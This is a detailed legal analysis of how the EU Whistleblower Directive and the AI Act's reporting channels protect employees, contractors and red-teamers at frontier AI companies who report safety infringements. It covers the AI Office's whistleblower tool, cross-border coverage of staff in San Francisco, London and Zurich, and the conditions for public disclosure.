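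- **Anthropic** publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses, which forbid former staff to criticise the company, in its severance agreements in July 2024. In 2025 it endorsed a Californian law that protects reports of specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as reports of violations.
- **OpenAI** had disputes over non-disparagement clauses and over terms that let it take back former employees' equity. In June 2024 these led to a "Right to Warn" campaign for stronger protection. The institute found no new incidents in the second half of 2025.
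- **Google DeepMind's** entry describes repeated conflicts between Google's management and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. The newest case is a lawsuit by a former Google Cloud director, who claims that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported misconduct.
- **Meta** used confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that a US labour authority found illegal. According to a British member of parliament, a former Facebook policy director faced a fine of $50,000 each time she broke an order not to criticise the company. Meta's answer is that she signed the agreement voluntarily.
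- **xAI** had a leak in July 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its Grok model.
- **Alibaba** dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault.

The institute found no public record of incidents involving DeepSeek or Z.ai. That is weak evidence of a healthy culture, because incidents also go unrecorded when people are afraid to speak up.

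It is hard to tell from the list how these companies would treat someone who told the AI Office about a systemic risk. Several of the cases concern workplace misconduct or privacy, and most happened before the Code existed. The cases about non-disparagement clauses are more relevant, since such a clause can discourage an employee from reporting anything, even if it is unenforceable. Article 24 of the Directive prevents employers from using an agreement to waive the rights it gives to reporting persons. An employee who reports an infringement can therefore rely on the Directive against such a clause, but if she reports a danger that breaks no law, she depends on her company choosing to follow an example in a voluntary code.

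## Who is protected, against what, and does it reach staff outside the EU?

The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of an infringement through work and could suffer for reporting it, whatever their job or nationality. But most people who build frontier models work in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the Directive probably does not protect them from their employers.

### Who around an AI company qualifies?

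Article 4 introduces its list of protected people with "at least", so the list is open (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019, EUR-Lex consolidated text). The recitals explain that these people need protection because they depend economically on an organisation they might report (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019, UK government copy). An Indian researcher in Paris has the same protection as her French colleague.

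Suppose an AI company hires an outside firm to evaluate its model, and one of the firm's testers reports that the company hid her results from the AI Office. The company cannot dismiss her, but it could retaliate by cancelling the firm's contract. Article 4(4) of the Directive extends protection to legal entities that a reporting person works for, and Article 19 lists early termination of a services contract as a form of retaliation. The firm's position is weaker if it reports in its own name, because a reporting person must be a natural person. It would be safer for a named employee to make the report.

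A freelance red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, qualifies for protection as a self-employed person. Volunteers who do the same work also qualify. The usual reprisal against freelancers is to stop giving them work, and the Directive's recitals mention loss of business and blacklisting.

According to recital 87 of the Directive, protection should cover retaliation that a customer encourages or tolerates, as well as retaliation that the employer takes on its own initiative. For example, an engineer at a cloud supplier might report that an AI company's servers are badly secured. If the AI company is the supplier's largest customer and complains, her employer might move her to a worse job.

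An independent researcher is much less likely to qualify. If she tests a public chatbot at home and gets it to explain how to make a pathogen, she is a bystander under the Directive. A university researcher who runs the same test for her job has a better argument, because she may deal with the company through her work, and the company could cut off her access to its models or complain to her dean. A research-access agreement would probably be enough contact, though merely using a public product may not be.

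A person without a work connection can still file a complaint. Complainants must give their identity and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. The complaint must also concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank.

An interviewer might tell a job applicant that the company's safety team has stopped testing. If the applicant reports this and the company warns other developers not to hire him, the warning is retaliation even though he never worked there.

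People who help with a report qualify too, but mostly if they have their own work connection. A colleague who helps the engineer organise her evidence is a "facilitator". Her husband qualifies if he works for one of the company's suppliers and could lose his job over the report. Koivula and Koch point out that only natural persons can be facilitators, so support organisations are not covered as facilitators. Under the recitals, member states should ensure that organisations giving confidential advice do not suffer for it, for instance by losing funding.

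### What may the company not do?

Article 19 of the Directive bans retaliation, including threats and attempts, and its list of fifteen examples is not exhaustive. Suppose a company responds to a researcher's report by moving her from safety testing to a product that nobody uses. That would count as retaliation, and the list includes a transfer of duties. Taking away her computing power because of the report would also count, although the list does not mention it.

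Article 23 of the Directive requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders reporting or tries to, as well as anyone who retaliates. This matters when a manager warns a team that people who talk to EU authorities will not get promoted, because there may be no retaliation if nobody has reported anything yet.

The reversed burden of proof matters most when the employer has another explanation for a dismissal. Suppose an engineer in Dublin tells the AI Office that her company released a model without a required evaluation. Six weeks later, the company dismisses her and eleven others in what it calls a restructuring. If she sues, she can prove the report with the AI Office's acknowledgement and the detriment with the dismissal letter, though she must also show that her report met the Directive's conditions. The company then has to justify the dismissal.

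If the company's July restructuring plan named her, the company will probably win, since nobody knew in July that she would make a report. If the plan said only that twelve people would go, and her manager lowered her performance score from 4 to 2 in late September, the company will have to explain the lower score and justify choosing her, even if the restructuring was real.

The result is less certain if the company had mixed reasons, for example if her work was poor but her manager was also angry about the report. Under Recital 93, the company must show that the dismissal was "not linked in any way" to the report, which it could not do here. A court that gives the recital its full weight would therefore find for her. But recitals are not binding, and Article 21 itself requires only justified grounds.

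The company might also say that it never knew about the report. This defence is strongest when she reported anonymously, although anonymity also makes retaliation less likely. Article 6(3) protects anonymous reporters who are later identified, but to prove retaliation she may have to show that her employer had worked out who she was.

### What can a court order?

Article 21(8) requires "full compensation", which the recitals say includes lost wages, future income, legal costs, medical expenses, and pain and suffering. The recitals also list reinstatement, and warn that if employers can pay compensation instead, large organisations might do so routinely. An AI company with billions in revenue could easily afford to compensate an engineer rather than reinstate them.

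Interim relief is a temporary order made while the case continues, such as one suspending a dismissal. The Directive requires member states to make it available in accordance with national law, so the conditions vary. It can matter a lot to AI staff because much of their pay is in shares that vest, meaning they are earned in instalments. If an engineer has 1,000 shares worth €300 each due to vest on 1 December and the company dismisses her on 10 November, she loses €300,000. At a salary of €12,000 a month, that is more than two years' pay. An order keeping her employed until 1 December would let her receive the shares. Otherwise, she would have to claim their value later and argue about what shares in a private company were worth.

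Reporting persons should also have access to free, independent advice. Legal aid is available in some proceedings, but in an ordinary employment case it depends largely on national law.

### Can she break her confidentiality agreement?

Someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can still disclose information it covers if she has reasonable grounds to believe that doing so is necessary to reveal a breach. Article 21(2) of the Whistleblower Directive then frees her from liability of any kind for the disclosure, so the company cannot successfully sue her for breaking the NDA. The agreement remains valid for everything else.

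Each piece of information in the report must be necessary. To show that the company ignored a failed cyber test, the engineer may need to send the test result and the release decision, but she doesn't need to send the code that trained the model. Including a copy of the model's weights in a report about poor security would most clearly go too far, since the access logs would prove the point without creating another copy that someone could steal.

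The same rule covers trade secrets. Article 21(7) treats their disclosure as lawful if the report meets the Directive's conditions, and authorities may use them only for proper follow-up. Koivula and Koch add that the disclosure must serve the public interest, but the Directive has no separate public-interest test. Their condition may come from the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, which has an exception for revealing wrongdoing that applies only if the person acted to protect the general public interest. That exception still matters to someone whose report falls outside the Whistleblower Directive.

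How a whistleblower obtained the information also matters, though probably less than many employees fear. Recital 92 gives immunity to people who copy documents they have lawful access to, or take them off the premises, even if their contract forbids it. The immunity also covers conduct that raises civil or employment liability, such as reading a co-worker's emails or opening files outside one's normal work.

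The immunity does not apply if getting the information was a criminal offence in itself, such as hacking or trespass. An engineer who opens a folder because someone forgot to remove her access is probably safe. If she logs in with a colleague's password instead, she may have committed a crime under national law, and the recital's example of a co-worker's emails would not necessarily protect her. Even if she were prosecuted for the login, she would still be protected against being sued over the report itself.

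### Waivers, exit agreements and equity

Article 24's ban on waivers covers company policies as well as contracts, including agreements made before a dispute to use private arbitration instead of the courts. Suppose an engineer accepts €100,000 in severance and promises never to contact a regulator about the company's models. She can still report a missing evaluation and keep the other terms of the deal. She can probably also settle an existing retaliation claim, since otherwise no such case could end by agreement, but the Directive does not address this directly.

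NDAs have been a particular concern at AI companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* mentions a 2024 letter to OpenAI from US senator Charles Grassley, who worried that the company's agreements might hinder whistleblowers. The dispute at OpenAI over equity shows how a company can add a financial penalty to such an agreement. An employee whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares may stay silent even if a lawyer tells her that the agreement is unenforceable.

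If a company cancels a former employee's vested shares because she reported an infringement, she suffers a financial loss, which Article 19 lists as a form of retaliation. The same applies if the company lets staff sell their shares once a year but leaves her out, so that she still owns her shares but cannot sell them. Leaving her out is an omission, which the Directive's definition of retaliation covers.

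The case is harder when a company asks every departing employee to sign a promise of silence and cancels the shares of anyone who refuses. An employee who refuses and has reported nothing has not suffered retaliation. She could argue that the company is attempting to hinder reporting, which Article 23 requires member states to penalise, but a penalty would not necessarily get her shares back. If she signs, she keeps the shares, and under Article 24 she can still report an infringement. Signing may therefore leave her better off, but she should get advice first because the promise could still bind her on matters the Directive does not cover.

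Staff of a European subsidiary usually receive their shares from the American parent company, under a separate agreement that specifies American law. The Directive covers direct and indirect retaliation and does not limit it to the formal employer, so in principle it should apply to a parent that cancels the shares in retaliation. But enforcing a European judgment against the parent may be much harder than recovering unpaid wages from the subsidiary.

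### What does the Directive leave alone?

The Directive's immunity for breaking confidentiality does not override rules on classified information. For example, a company might test its model with a government laboratory that classifies the results. An employee can report that the company never completed its own assessment, but if she includes the classified results, she risks prosecution and the Directive will not protect her. Member states also keep their responsibility for national security.

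Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, is a more common problem. An engineer may have an email in which an outside law firm tells the company that its risk assessment is inadequate. The email would be excellent evidence, but the Directive leaves national rules on privilege in place, so she is safer reporting the facts behind the firm's advice. Emails from in-house lawyers are less certain to be privileged. The Court of Justice denied them privilege in the Commission's competition investigations in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), but some national laws protect them.

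Member states must also penalise people who knowingly report false information, and must provide for compensation to anyone harmed by it. An engineer who invents a failed test to stop a release she thinks is dangerous commits this offence even if she is right about the danger. According to recital 102, the penalties should be proportionate so that they do not discourage others from reporting.

### Does protection depend on the contract or the place of work?

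Koivula and Koch write that the professional relationship "must be governed by EU law". They conclude that the Directive covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract, and people who work abroad under an EU contract.

The Directive has no clause on staff outside the EU. It works through national laws, such as Ireland's or Germany's, and these laws, rather than EU law, govern employment contracts as a whole. Courts in the EU use the Rome I Regulation to decide which country's law applies to a contract, except in Denmark, which has its own rules.

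Rome I lets an employer and employee choose the law that governs their contract, but this choice cannot remove protections that the employee could not waive under the law that would otherwise apply. *The determination of the law applicable to the employment contract*, from the Belgian Federal Public Service Employment, explains how to identify this default law. It is normally the law of the country where the employee habitually works or, if there is no such country, the country where the place of business that hired her is located. If the contract is more closely connected with another country, that country's law can apply instead.

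If an engineer habitually works in Berlin for an American company, the German whistleblower law should protect her even if her contract chooses Californian law, because employees cannot waive the Directive's rights. Koivula and Koch are therefore right about staff in the EU on foreign contracts. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Ingmar* (2000), where a sales agent in the UK, then a member state, kept rights under an EU directive even though the contract with a Californian company chose Californian law.

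Temporary moves do not usually change which law applies. Under Rome I's recitals, work abroad is temporary if the employee is expected to return to her country of origin. A Dublin engineer who spends six months in San Francisco therefore normally remains under Irish law, and a San Francisco engineer on a three-month visit to Paris normally remains under Californian law. A French court could still apply certain French rules as "overriding mandatory provisions", but under Rome I it may do so only in exceptional circumstances.

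The claim that staff abroad on EU contracts are protected is much less secure. Suppose an engineer who lives and works permanently in San Francisco agrees with an Irish company that Irish law will govern their contract. Rome I allows this choice, but the choice does not settle whether Ireland's whistleblower statute covers someone who works in California.

The closest precedent is the Court of Justice's *Agro Foreign Trade & Agency Ltd v Petersime NV* (2017). A Belgian company had an agent in Turkey under a contract that specified Belgian law. When the company ended the contract, the agent claimed an indemnity that an EU directive gives commercial agents. Legalmondo's *Commercial Agents outside the EEA* explains that the Belgian act implementing the directive applied only to agents working in Belgium. According to Lexgo's *The CJEU decides it is lawful to exclude Turkish agents*, the Court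 held that EU law did not preclude this limit.

By analogy, a member state could limit its whistleblower law to people who work on its territory. The engineer could reply that the directive on agents exists partly to protect agents in the internal market, whereas the Whistleblower Directive exists to enforce EU law, for which evidence from California is as useful as evidence from Dublin. She could also cite *Boukhalfa* (1996), in which the Court held that a Belgian woman working at the German embassy in Algiers could rely on EU rules for workers in those parts of her employment relationship that German law governed. Article 4 of the Whistleblower Directive takes its definition of a worker from the same area of law.

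These are decent arguments, but *Boukhalfa* concerned discrimination by a member state, and no court seems to have applied it to whistleblowers. An EU contract may therefore protect someone who lives in San Francisco, depending on the national statute, but she cannot be sure that it does.

### San Francisco

An engineer in San Francisco with an American employer and a Californian contract can report an infringement to the AI Office if she knows that her company skipped an evaluation for a model on sale in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people "professionally connected" to providers and does not mention a residence requirement.

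She can use the AI Office's whistleblowing channel, but the Directive almost certainly does not protect her if the company dismisses her for it. She habitually works in California, a Californian court would not apply an Irish or French employment statute, and she has no European employer to sue. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by the organisation Koch founded, reaches the same conclusion.

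If the Directive does not reach staff in the United States, American law may not protect them either. California's general whistleblower statute covers violations of local, state and federal rules, not European ones. California's 2025 AI law protects reports about certain grave dangers when they are made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or some people inside the company, but it does not mention foreign regulators. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets likewise refers to lawyers and American officials, not foreign regulators. An American engineer who reports only to the AI Office could therefore be breaking her contract, even though she is helping to enforce EU law.

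AIWI suggests that she may instead qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if her information also shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, although this requires a separate procedure. In May 2025, Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it would protect reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI.

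Her colleagues in Europe are better protected. If she tells an engineer at the Dublin office about the skipped evaluation in the course of their work, and he reports it, Irish law protects him, but it does not protect her if the company finds out who told him.

### London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several American developers have offices there. The UK never had to implement the Directive because its transition period after leaving the EU ended on 31 December 2020, almost a year before the implementation deadline. The UK kept its own version of Rome I, *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), but under those rules someone who habitually works in London normally gets British employment protection.

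Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act better than California law does. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a failure to comply with a legal obligation, including one under foreign law, so it can cover a report that someone has breached the AI Act. It also covers disclosures about danger to a person's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

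British law protects an engineer in London fairly easily if she reports to her employer or to a body on the government's list, which consists mainly of British regulators. The AI Office is a foreign body, so she would probably have to meet stricter conditions to be protected when reporting there. Among other things, she must act reasonably, and she must usually have told her employer first or have reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. She is therefore in a stronger position if she reports internally before writing to the AI Office, whereas her colleague in Dublin can report internally first or go straight to the AI Office.

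### Dublin or Zurich

An engineer in Dublin has the full protection of Irish law, even if her contract specifies Californian law and her report is about the American parent company that developed the model. If the parent orders the Irish subsidiary to dismiss her, the subsidiary still has to justify the dismissal.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all opened offices in Zurich, which is outside the EU. Switzerland has not adopted the Directive, and its parliament rejected a whistleblower law for the private sector in 2020. If a Swiss court finds a dismissal abusive, compensation is limited to six months' pay, and the employee generally cannot get her job back.

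An engineer in Zurich who reports to the AI Office may also face prosecution. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to pass a business secret to a foreign authority. In 1973, Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel, told the European Commission about the company's anti-competitive practices. The Commission fined Roche, but Swiss police arrested Adams, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985, the Court of Justice held that the Commission owed him damages for failing to protect his identity, but halved the damages because he had not done enough to protect himself. The engineer should see a Swiss lawyer before she sends the AI Office anything.

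## Where can a report go, and how does the AI Office's channel work?

An employee who knows of an infringement can tell her company, a national authority, an EU body or, under extra conditions, the public. Only the AI Office can act on a report about a general-purpose model. But the Directive's rules on handling reports bind national authorities, so the AI Office's duties to people who report to it are less clear.

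### Telling the company or a national authority

Article 9 gives a company seven days to acknowledge an internal report. An impartial person or department must then follow it up and give the employee feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. This route suits problems that managers don't know about. If a safety test never ran because a script crashed, the team can probably run it the next day, while a regulator might need months to find out what happened.

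The recitals of the 2019 Directive give examples of when reporting to an authority is the better choice. The person ultimately responsible may be involved in the breach, someone may destroy the evidence, or people's safety may require urgent action. An engineer whose head of research personally cancelled the test has at least the first of these reasons.

National authorities have similar duties. Under Article 11 of the consolidated Whistleblower Directive, they must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They must also tell the reporting person the final outcome of any investigation. Article 12 requires them to accept oral reports and to offer a meeting on request.

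A national authority that receives a report about a general-purpose model cannot investigate the model. It is required to forward the report to the competent EU body only "where provided for under Union or national law", so the employee should ask whether it has forwarded the report. The Directive allows authorities to refuse anonymous reports, and some do.

Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office had its own channel, expected reports to national authorities to bring the strongest protection, with the authority referring cases to the EU where needed. Since August, a report to the AI Office has brought the same protection under Article 6(4), but only the national route has binding deadlines. In some countries the authority can also certify that a person qualifies for protection, which could help in court.

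### One report through the AI Office's tool

Suppose an engineer in Paris knows that her company released a model in September without testing whether it could carry out cyberattacks. On 5 October 2026 she opens the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, which the Commission launched on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025).

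As an employee of a provider, she may use the AI Office's channel. Former employees, self-employed collaborators and shareholders may also use it, according to the Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). AIWI adds contractors and suppliers.

She can write in French, since the European Commission accepts reports in any EU language, and she can attach documents. She can stay anonymous and still follow her report's progress and answer questions through the tool's secure inbox. If she stops checking the inbox, the AI Office probably has no other way to reach her, and even a simple question, such as which version of the model she means, could go unanswered.

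The AI Office's inbox hides the reporter's name, but her evidence may still identify her. If only four people had access to the test log she attaches, anyone at the company who saw the log could narrow the source to those four. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the AI Office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The AI Office can also avoid drawing attention to her by asking the company for the evaluation records of several models. She should not use a work computer, because Koivula and Koch warn that employers may monitor it.

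The European Commission's page on the tool promises updates but gives no deadlines. Eucrim reports that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen working days whether it is competent. AIWI gives the first deadline as "7 days", without mentioning working days. The difference is small in an ordinary month:

| Step | Counting working days | Counting calendar days |
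| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgement | Wednesday 14 October | Monday 12 October |
| Decision on competence | Friday 23 October | Monday 19 October |

It could be larger over Christmas, when the Commission's offices usually close. An employee who has heard nothing after a week should assume the deadline is in working days and wait a little longer.

If the AI Office is competent, it aims to give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Neither eucrim nor AIWI specifies when this period starts. If it starts with an acknowledgement on 14 October, the engineer should have feedback by 14 January 2027, or by 14 April in exceptional circumstances. If the AI Office is not competent, for instance because the report is about a hospital's own AI system, AIWI expects it to refer her to the right national channel.

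### The tool accepts more than the Directive protects

AIWI quotes the tool's invitation to report possible violations of the AI Act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee could therefore use it to report a dangerous practice that breaks no law. The AI Office could assess her concern and reply, but the Directive would not necessarily protect her if her employer found out.

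A whistleblower could argue that the Commission's invitation gave her reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered her information. This argument is fair if she tried to identify a duty and got it wrong. It is much weaker if she knew that her company had broken no rule, because an authority's willingness to read a report does not change what the Directive covers.

The Directive does not give the AI Office power to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, although Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* refers to the Office's "powers" to do so from August 2026. If the company dismisses the engineer in Paris, she has to enforce her rights under French law in a French court.

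### Two other channels

The AI Office has two complaint channels that are easy to confuse with the whistleblower tool. An insider who uses either of them by mistake has to give her name.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
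| Article 85 complaint form | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Article 89(2) channel | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | Articles 53 to 55 | No |

The Article 85 form is mainly for users, consumer groups and other outsiders. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, it mostly covers systems built by the provider of the underlying model or by a company in the same group, and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. A customer could use it to complain that a developer conceals that its chatbot is a machine. The European Commission gives each complaint a reference number, treats it confidentially and may refer it to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

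The engineer in Paris should not use this form, because a missing evaluation infringes Article 55. If she used it by mistake, Article 6(4) should still protect her because she would have reported to an EU body, but she would have given up her anonymity.

The third channel is for what the AI Act calls downstream providers. For example, a firm in Milan might build medical software on an American company's model and find that the documentation hides a known fault. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm would email a signed form explaining why it qualifies as a downstream provider and why it believes the American company infringed the Act. Signing is a commercial risk because the American company could cut off the firm's access to the model. One of the firm's engineers could instead report the same facts through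 the whistleblower tool, with the Directive's protection.

None of the three channels is meant for an independent researcher who finds at home that a model has weak safeguards, because the Article 85 form excludes infringements of Article 55. She can still write to the AI Office.

### Are the AI Office's procedures duties or promises?

The AI Office's deadlines are mostly voluntary commitments. Article 11 of the Directive requires member states to make sure that "competent authorities" meet its deadlines, and Article 5(14) defines a competent authority as a national one. Under recital 69, the Directive should leave the existing reporting channels of the Commission and other EU bodies as they are, while ensuring common minimum standards of protection for people who use them.

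Article 87 of the AI Act does not change the Directive's definition of a competent authority, and a court would probably want clearer wording before it imposed the duties in Article 11 of the Directive on an EU institution. Still, one could argue that Article 87 must extend those duties to the AI Office. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which binds the Commission too, and only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so the duties would otherwise be of little use for reports about those models.

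The Commission does not seem to think that Article 11 binds the AI Office. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, describes the AI Office's commitment to the Directive's confidentiality standard as voluntary. An acknowledgement within seven working days can also arrive nine or more calendar days after the report, which would be too late for a national authority. But the Directive has no equivalent to the AI Office's promise to decide within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle a report.

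These promises still have some legal value. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for a cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without giving good reasons. It is uncertain whether a court would apply this to deadlines on a website. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about poor administration by EU institutions, is a more practical remedy. The engineer in Paris can complain to the Ombudsman that the AI Office never answered, although the Ombudsman's conclusions are not binding. Her American colleague in San Francisco generally can't, because only EU citizens and residents have the right to complain.

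Confidentiality has a firmer legal basis than the deadlines. The EU treaties require officials to keep professional secrets, and EU data protection law binds the Commission. The Commission can also owe damages if it fails to protect a source's identity, as Stanley Adams's case against it shows.

### What if the AI Office never answers?

Suppose the engineer has still heard nothing by May 2027 and wants to give the story to a newspaper. Article 15(1)(a) of the Directive protects a public disclosure if the person first reported "externally" and no appropriate action followed within the time limit. But the Directive defines external reporting as reporting to competent authorities, which are national, so on a literal reading her report to the AI Office does not count.

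She would rely on Article 6(4), which protects people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". She would argue that if silence from a French authority would allow her to go public, silence from the AI Office should too. She could add that the literal reading would force her to write to an authority that cannot investigate the model, just to start a deadline. Her employer would reply that Article 6(4) protects only the report to the EU body, and that a later disclosure to a newspaper has to satisfy Article 15 on its own.

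Her reading is probably better, since recital 69 aims at common minimum standards throughout the EU. But the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided the point, and she would be risking her job by relying on that reading. Koivula and Koch's guide describes how an authority's failure to respond can permit public disclosure, but it concerns national authorities and warns that member states have implemented this part of the Directive differently.

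She could reduce the risk by sending her report to a French authority as well. That is clearly an external report, but more officials would know what she knows, and the French authority might simply forward the report to Brussels. Her employer could then argue that forwarding it was appropriate action. But under recital 79, whether action was appropriate depends on the authorities' duty to check the allegations and end any breach, and forwarding the report does neither. She would still be better off with both reports than with one.

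Article 15(1)(a) poses another risk. It requires that no appropriate action "was taken" and, unlike the Directive's other grounds for going public, does not mention the reporter's reasonable belief. If the AI Office had questioned her company in February without telling her, the condition might not have been met. Before she contacts a newspaper, she should ask through the inbox whether the AI Office has taken any action, and keep a copy of the question.

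### Going public first

Article 15(1)(b) also protects people who go public without reporting to anyone first, if they have reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because of an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage
- reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation
- an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company

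The danger condition could well apply to some infringements of the AI Act, such as when a company's security is so poor that outsiders are already copying the weights of a model that can help people make pathogens. Once the weights are on the internet, nobody can get them back, so the damage would be irreversible. A missing copyright policy would clearly not meet the condition. The employee doesn't have to show that the harm is likely, because the condition includes the word "may".

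Even in an emergency, she should publish only what is necessary to reveal the breach. She can say that the company has left a serious flaw unfixed for five months and leave out how to exploit it.

The tool makes the second condition harder to meet. Before it existed, an employee could argue that writing to the AI Office would expose her to retaliation. Her employer can now answer that she could have reported anonymously. She would need a specific reason why anonymity would not have protected her, such as that only she had seen the evidence.

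A general belief that regulators are too slow, or that the AI Office is too small and busy, is unlikely to satisfy the third condition, because Article 15 refers to "the particular circumstances of the case". Evidence that managers have told staff to delete the test logs this weekend would be much better.

Public disclosure can extend beyond the press. The recitals also mention social media, elected officials, trade unions and civil society organisations. An engineer who sends her evidence to a member of parliament or a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety may have to meet the conditions of Article 15, even if neither publishes anything. Seeking confidential advice from a lawyer is not public disclosure. Article 15 also does not apply to direct disclosures to the press under special national rules on freedom of expression, such as Sweden's.

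### What the Code's chairs asked for

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter had asked for a channel like this in July 2025. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they described whistleblower protection as one of the remaining legal gaps in the oversight of frontier AI. They wanted the AI Office's channel to offer the same rights as national ones, including response times, options for public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets. They also asked for anonymous communication and efforts to publicise the channel.

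The tool provides anonymity, which the Directive does not require of national authorities. It also has response times, but these are only promises. The Commission describes an inbox for written reports and does not mention the telephone line or the meetings that national authorities must offer.

Public disclosure is the weakest point, because the AI Office cannot decide what Article 15 means. It could at least state publicly that it regards a report through the tool as equivalent to an external report. A national court would not have to agree, but the statement would strengthen the case of an employee who relied on it.

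The Directive's immunity for disclosing trade secrets now covers reports of AI Act infringements, which it did not when the tool opened. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the AI Office to respect trade secrets in the information it receives.

Article 9 of the Directive does more than the Code to make the AI Office's channel known. It requires companies that must have an internal channel to also give clear information on how to report to national authorities and, "where relevant", to EU bodies. The AI Office is relevant to a company that develops a frontier model, so a policy that mentions only the company's own hotline and a national regulator is probably incomplete.

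### What can the AI Office do with a report?

The AI Office needs more evidence than an employee's accusation to fine a company. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission powers to obtain that evidence and act on it. None of these articles lets the Commission search a company's offices, so an insider who knows which documents exist can be very useful.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to check whether the provider complies with the Act. Without a tip, the AI Office might ask for a summary of the company's safety testing and get 80 polished pages. After the report from Paris, it can ask for the dated results of the cyber tests on the model released in September. Since those results do not exist, the company has to admit that or give a misleading answer and risk a fine for that too.

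Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the company has not provided enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first, and the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission can also request access to the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including source code. In this case, the AI Office could have someone run the missing cyber test.

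Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the article does not list Article 55 alongside them. For systemic risks, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An employee who reports missing technical documentation may see a result sooner than one who reports weak safeguards, because the AI Office may have to evaluate the model before it can request better safeguards. The Commission can still fine a provider for infringing Article 55 without going through Article 93.

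Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year of enforcement. This is one person's forecast, based on how enforcement of the EU's data protection and network security laws started. More corrective orders would be good news for many whistleblowers, since someone who reports a missing test probably wants the test done more than they want the company fined.

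### Staff and numbers

The AI Office employs more than 125 people, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Only some of them enforce the rules on models. Its six units include one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance, while others work in areas such as robotics, health and innovation policy. If the staff were spread evenly across the units, those two would have about 40 people together.

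The Code's chairs wanted 200 people implementing the Act, including 100 in the AI Safety unit. They also thought the Commission needed to recruit faster and pay more to compete for technical experts. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff expertise matters to a whistleblower because her report may be a spreadsheet of test scores, and the staff who read it need to recognize what is missing.

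The European Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of people who have used it. The annual statistics that the Directive requires do not fill this gap, because they cover reports to national authorities. An employee could learn little about her chances from the number of reports alone. The share that led to a request for information, and how often the AI Office met its own deadlines, would be more useful.

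### Rewards and advice

The AI Office does not pay for information, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. AIWI notes that 20% of the SEC's awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. At the SEC's minimum rate, a fine of €600 million under the AI Act would earn the whistleblower €60 million.

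A reward like that would change the decision for an engineer at a frontier AI company who holds valuable shares. But rewards would also burden the AI Office. The American regulator receives well over 10,000 tips a year, more than three people could read carefully. Rewards also depend on a fine, so they would do little for someone whose report leads a company to fix its security before anyone is harmed.

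For now, the AI Office mainly offers hesitant employees anonymity and advice. In AIWI's survey of people who work at frontier AI companies, one respondent wanted a channel where you could be certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". AIWI, which had campaigned for better channels, does not say how many other respondents agreed. The AI Office partly meets that wish by advising people on the reporting process and on whether its channel is the right one.

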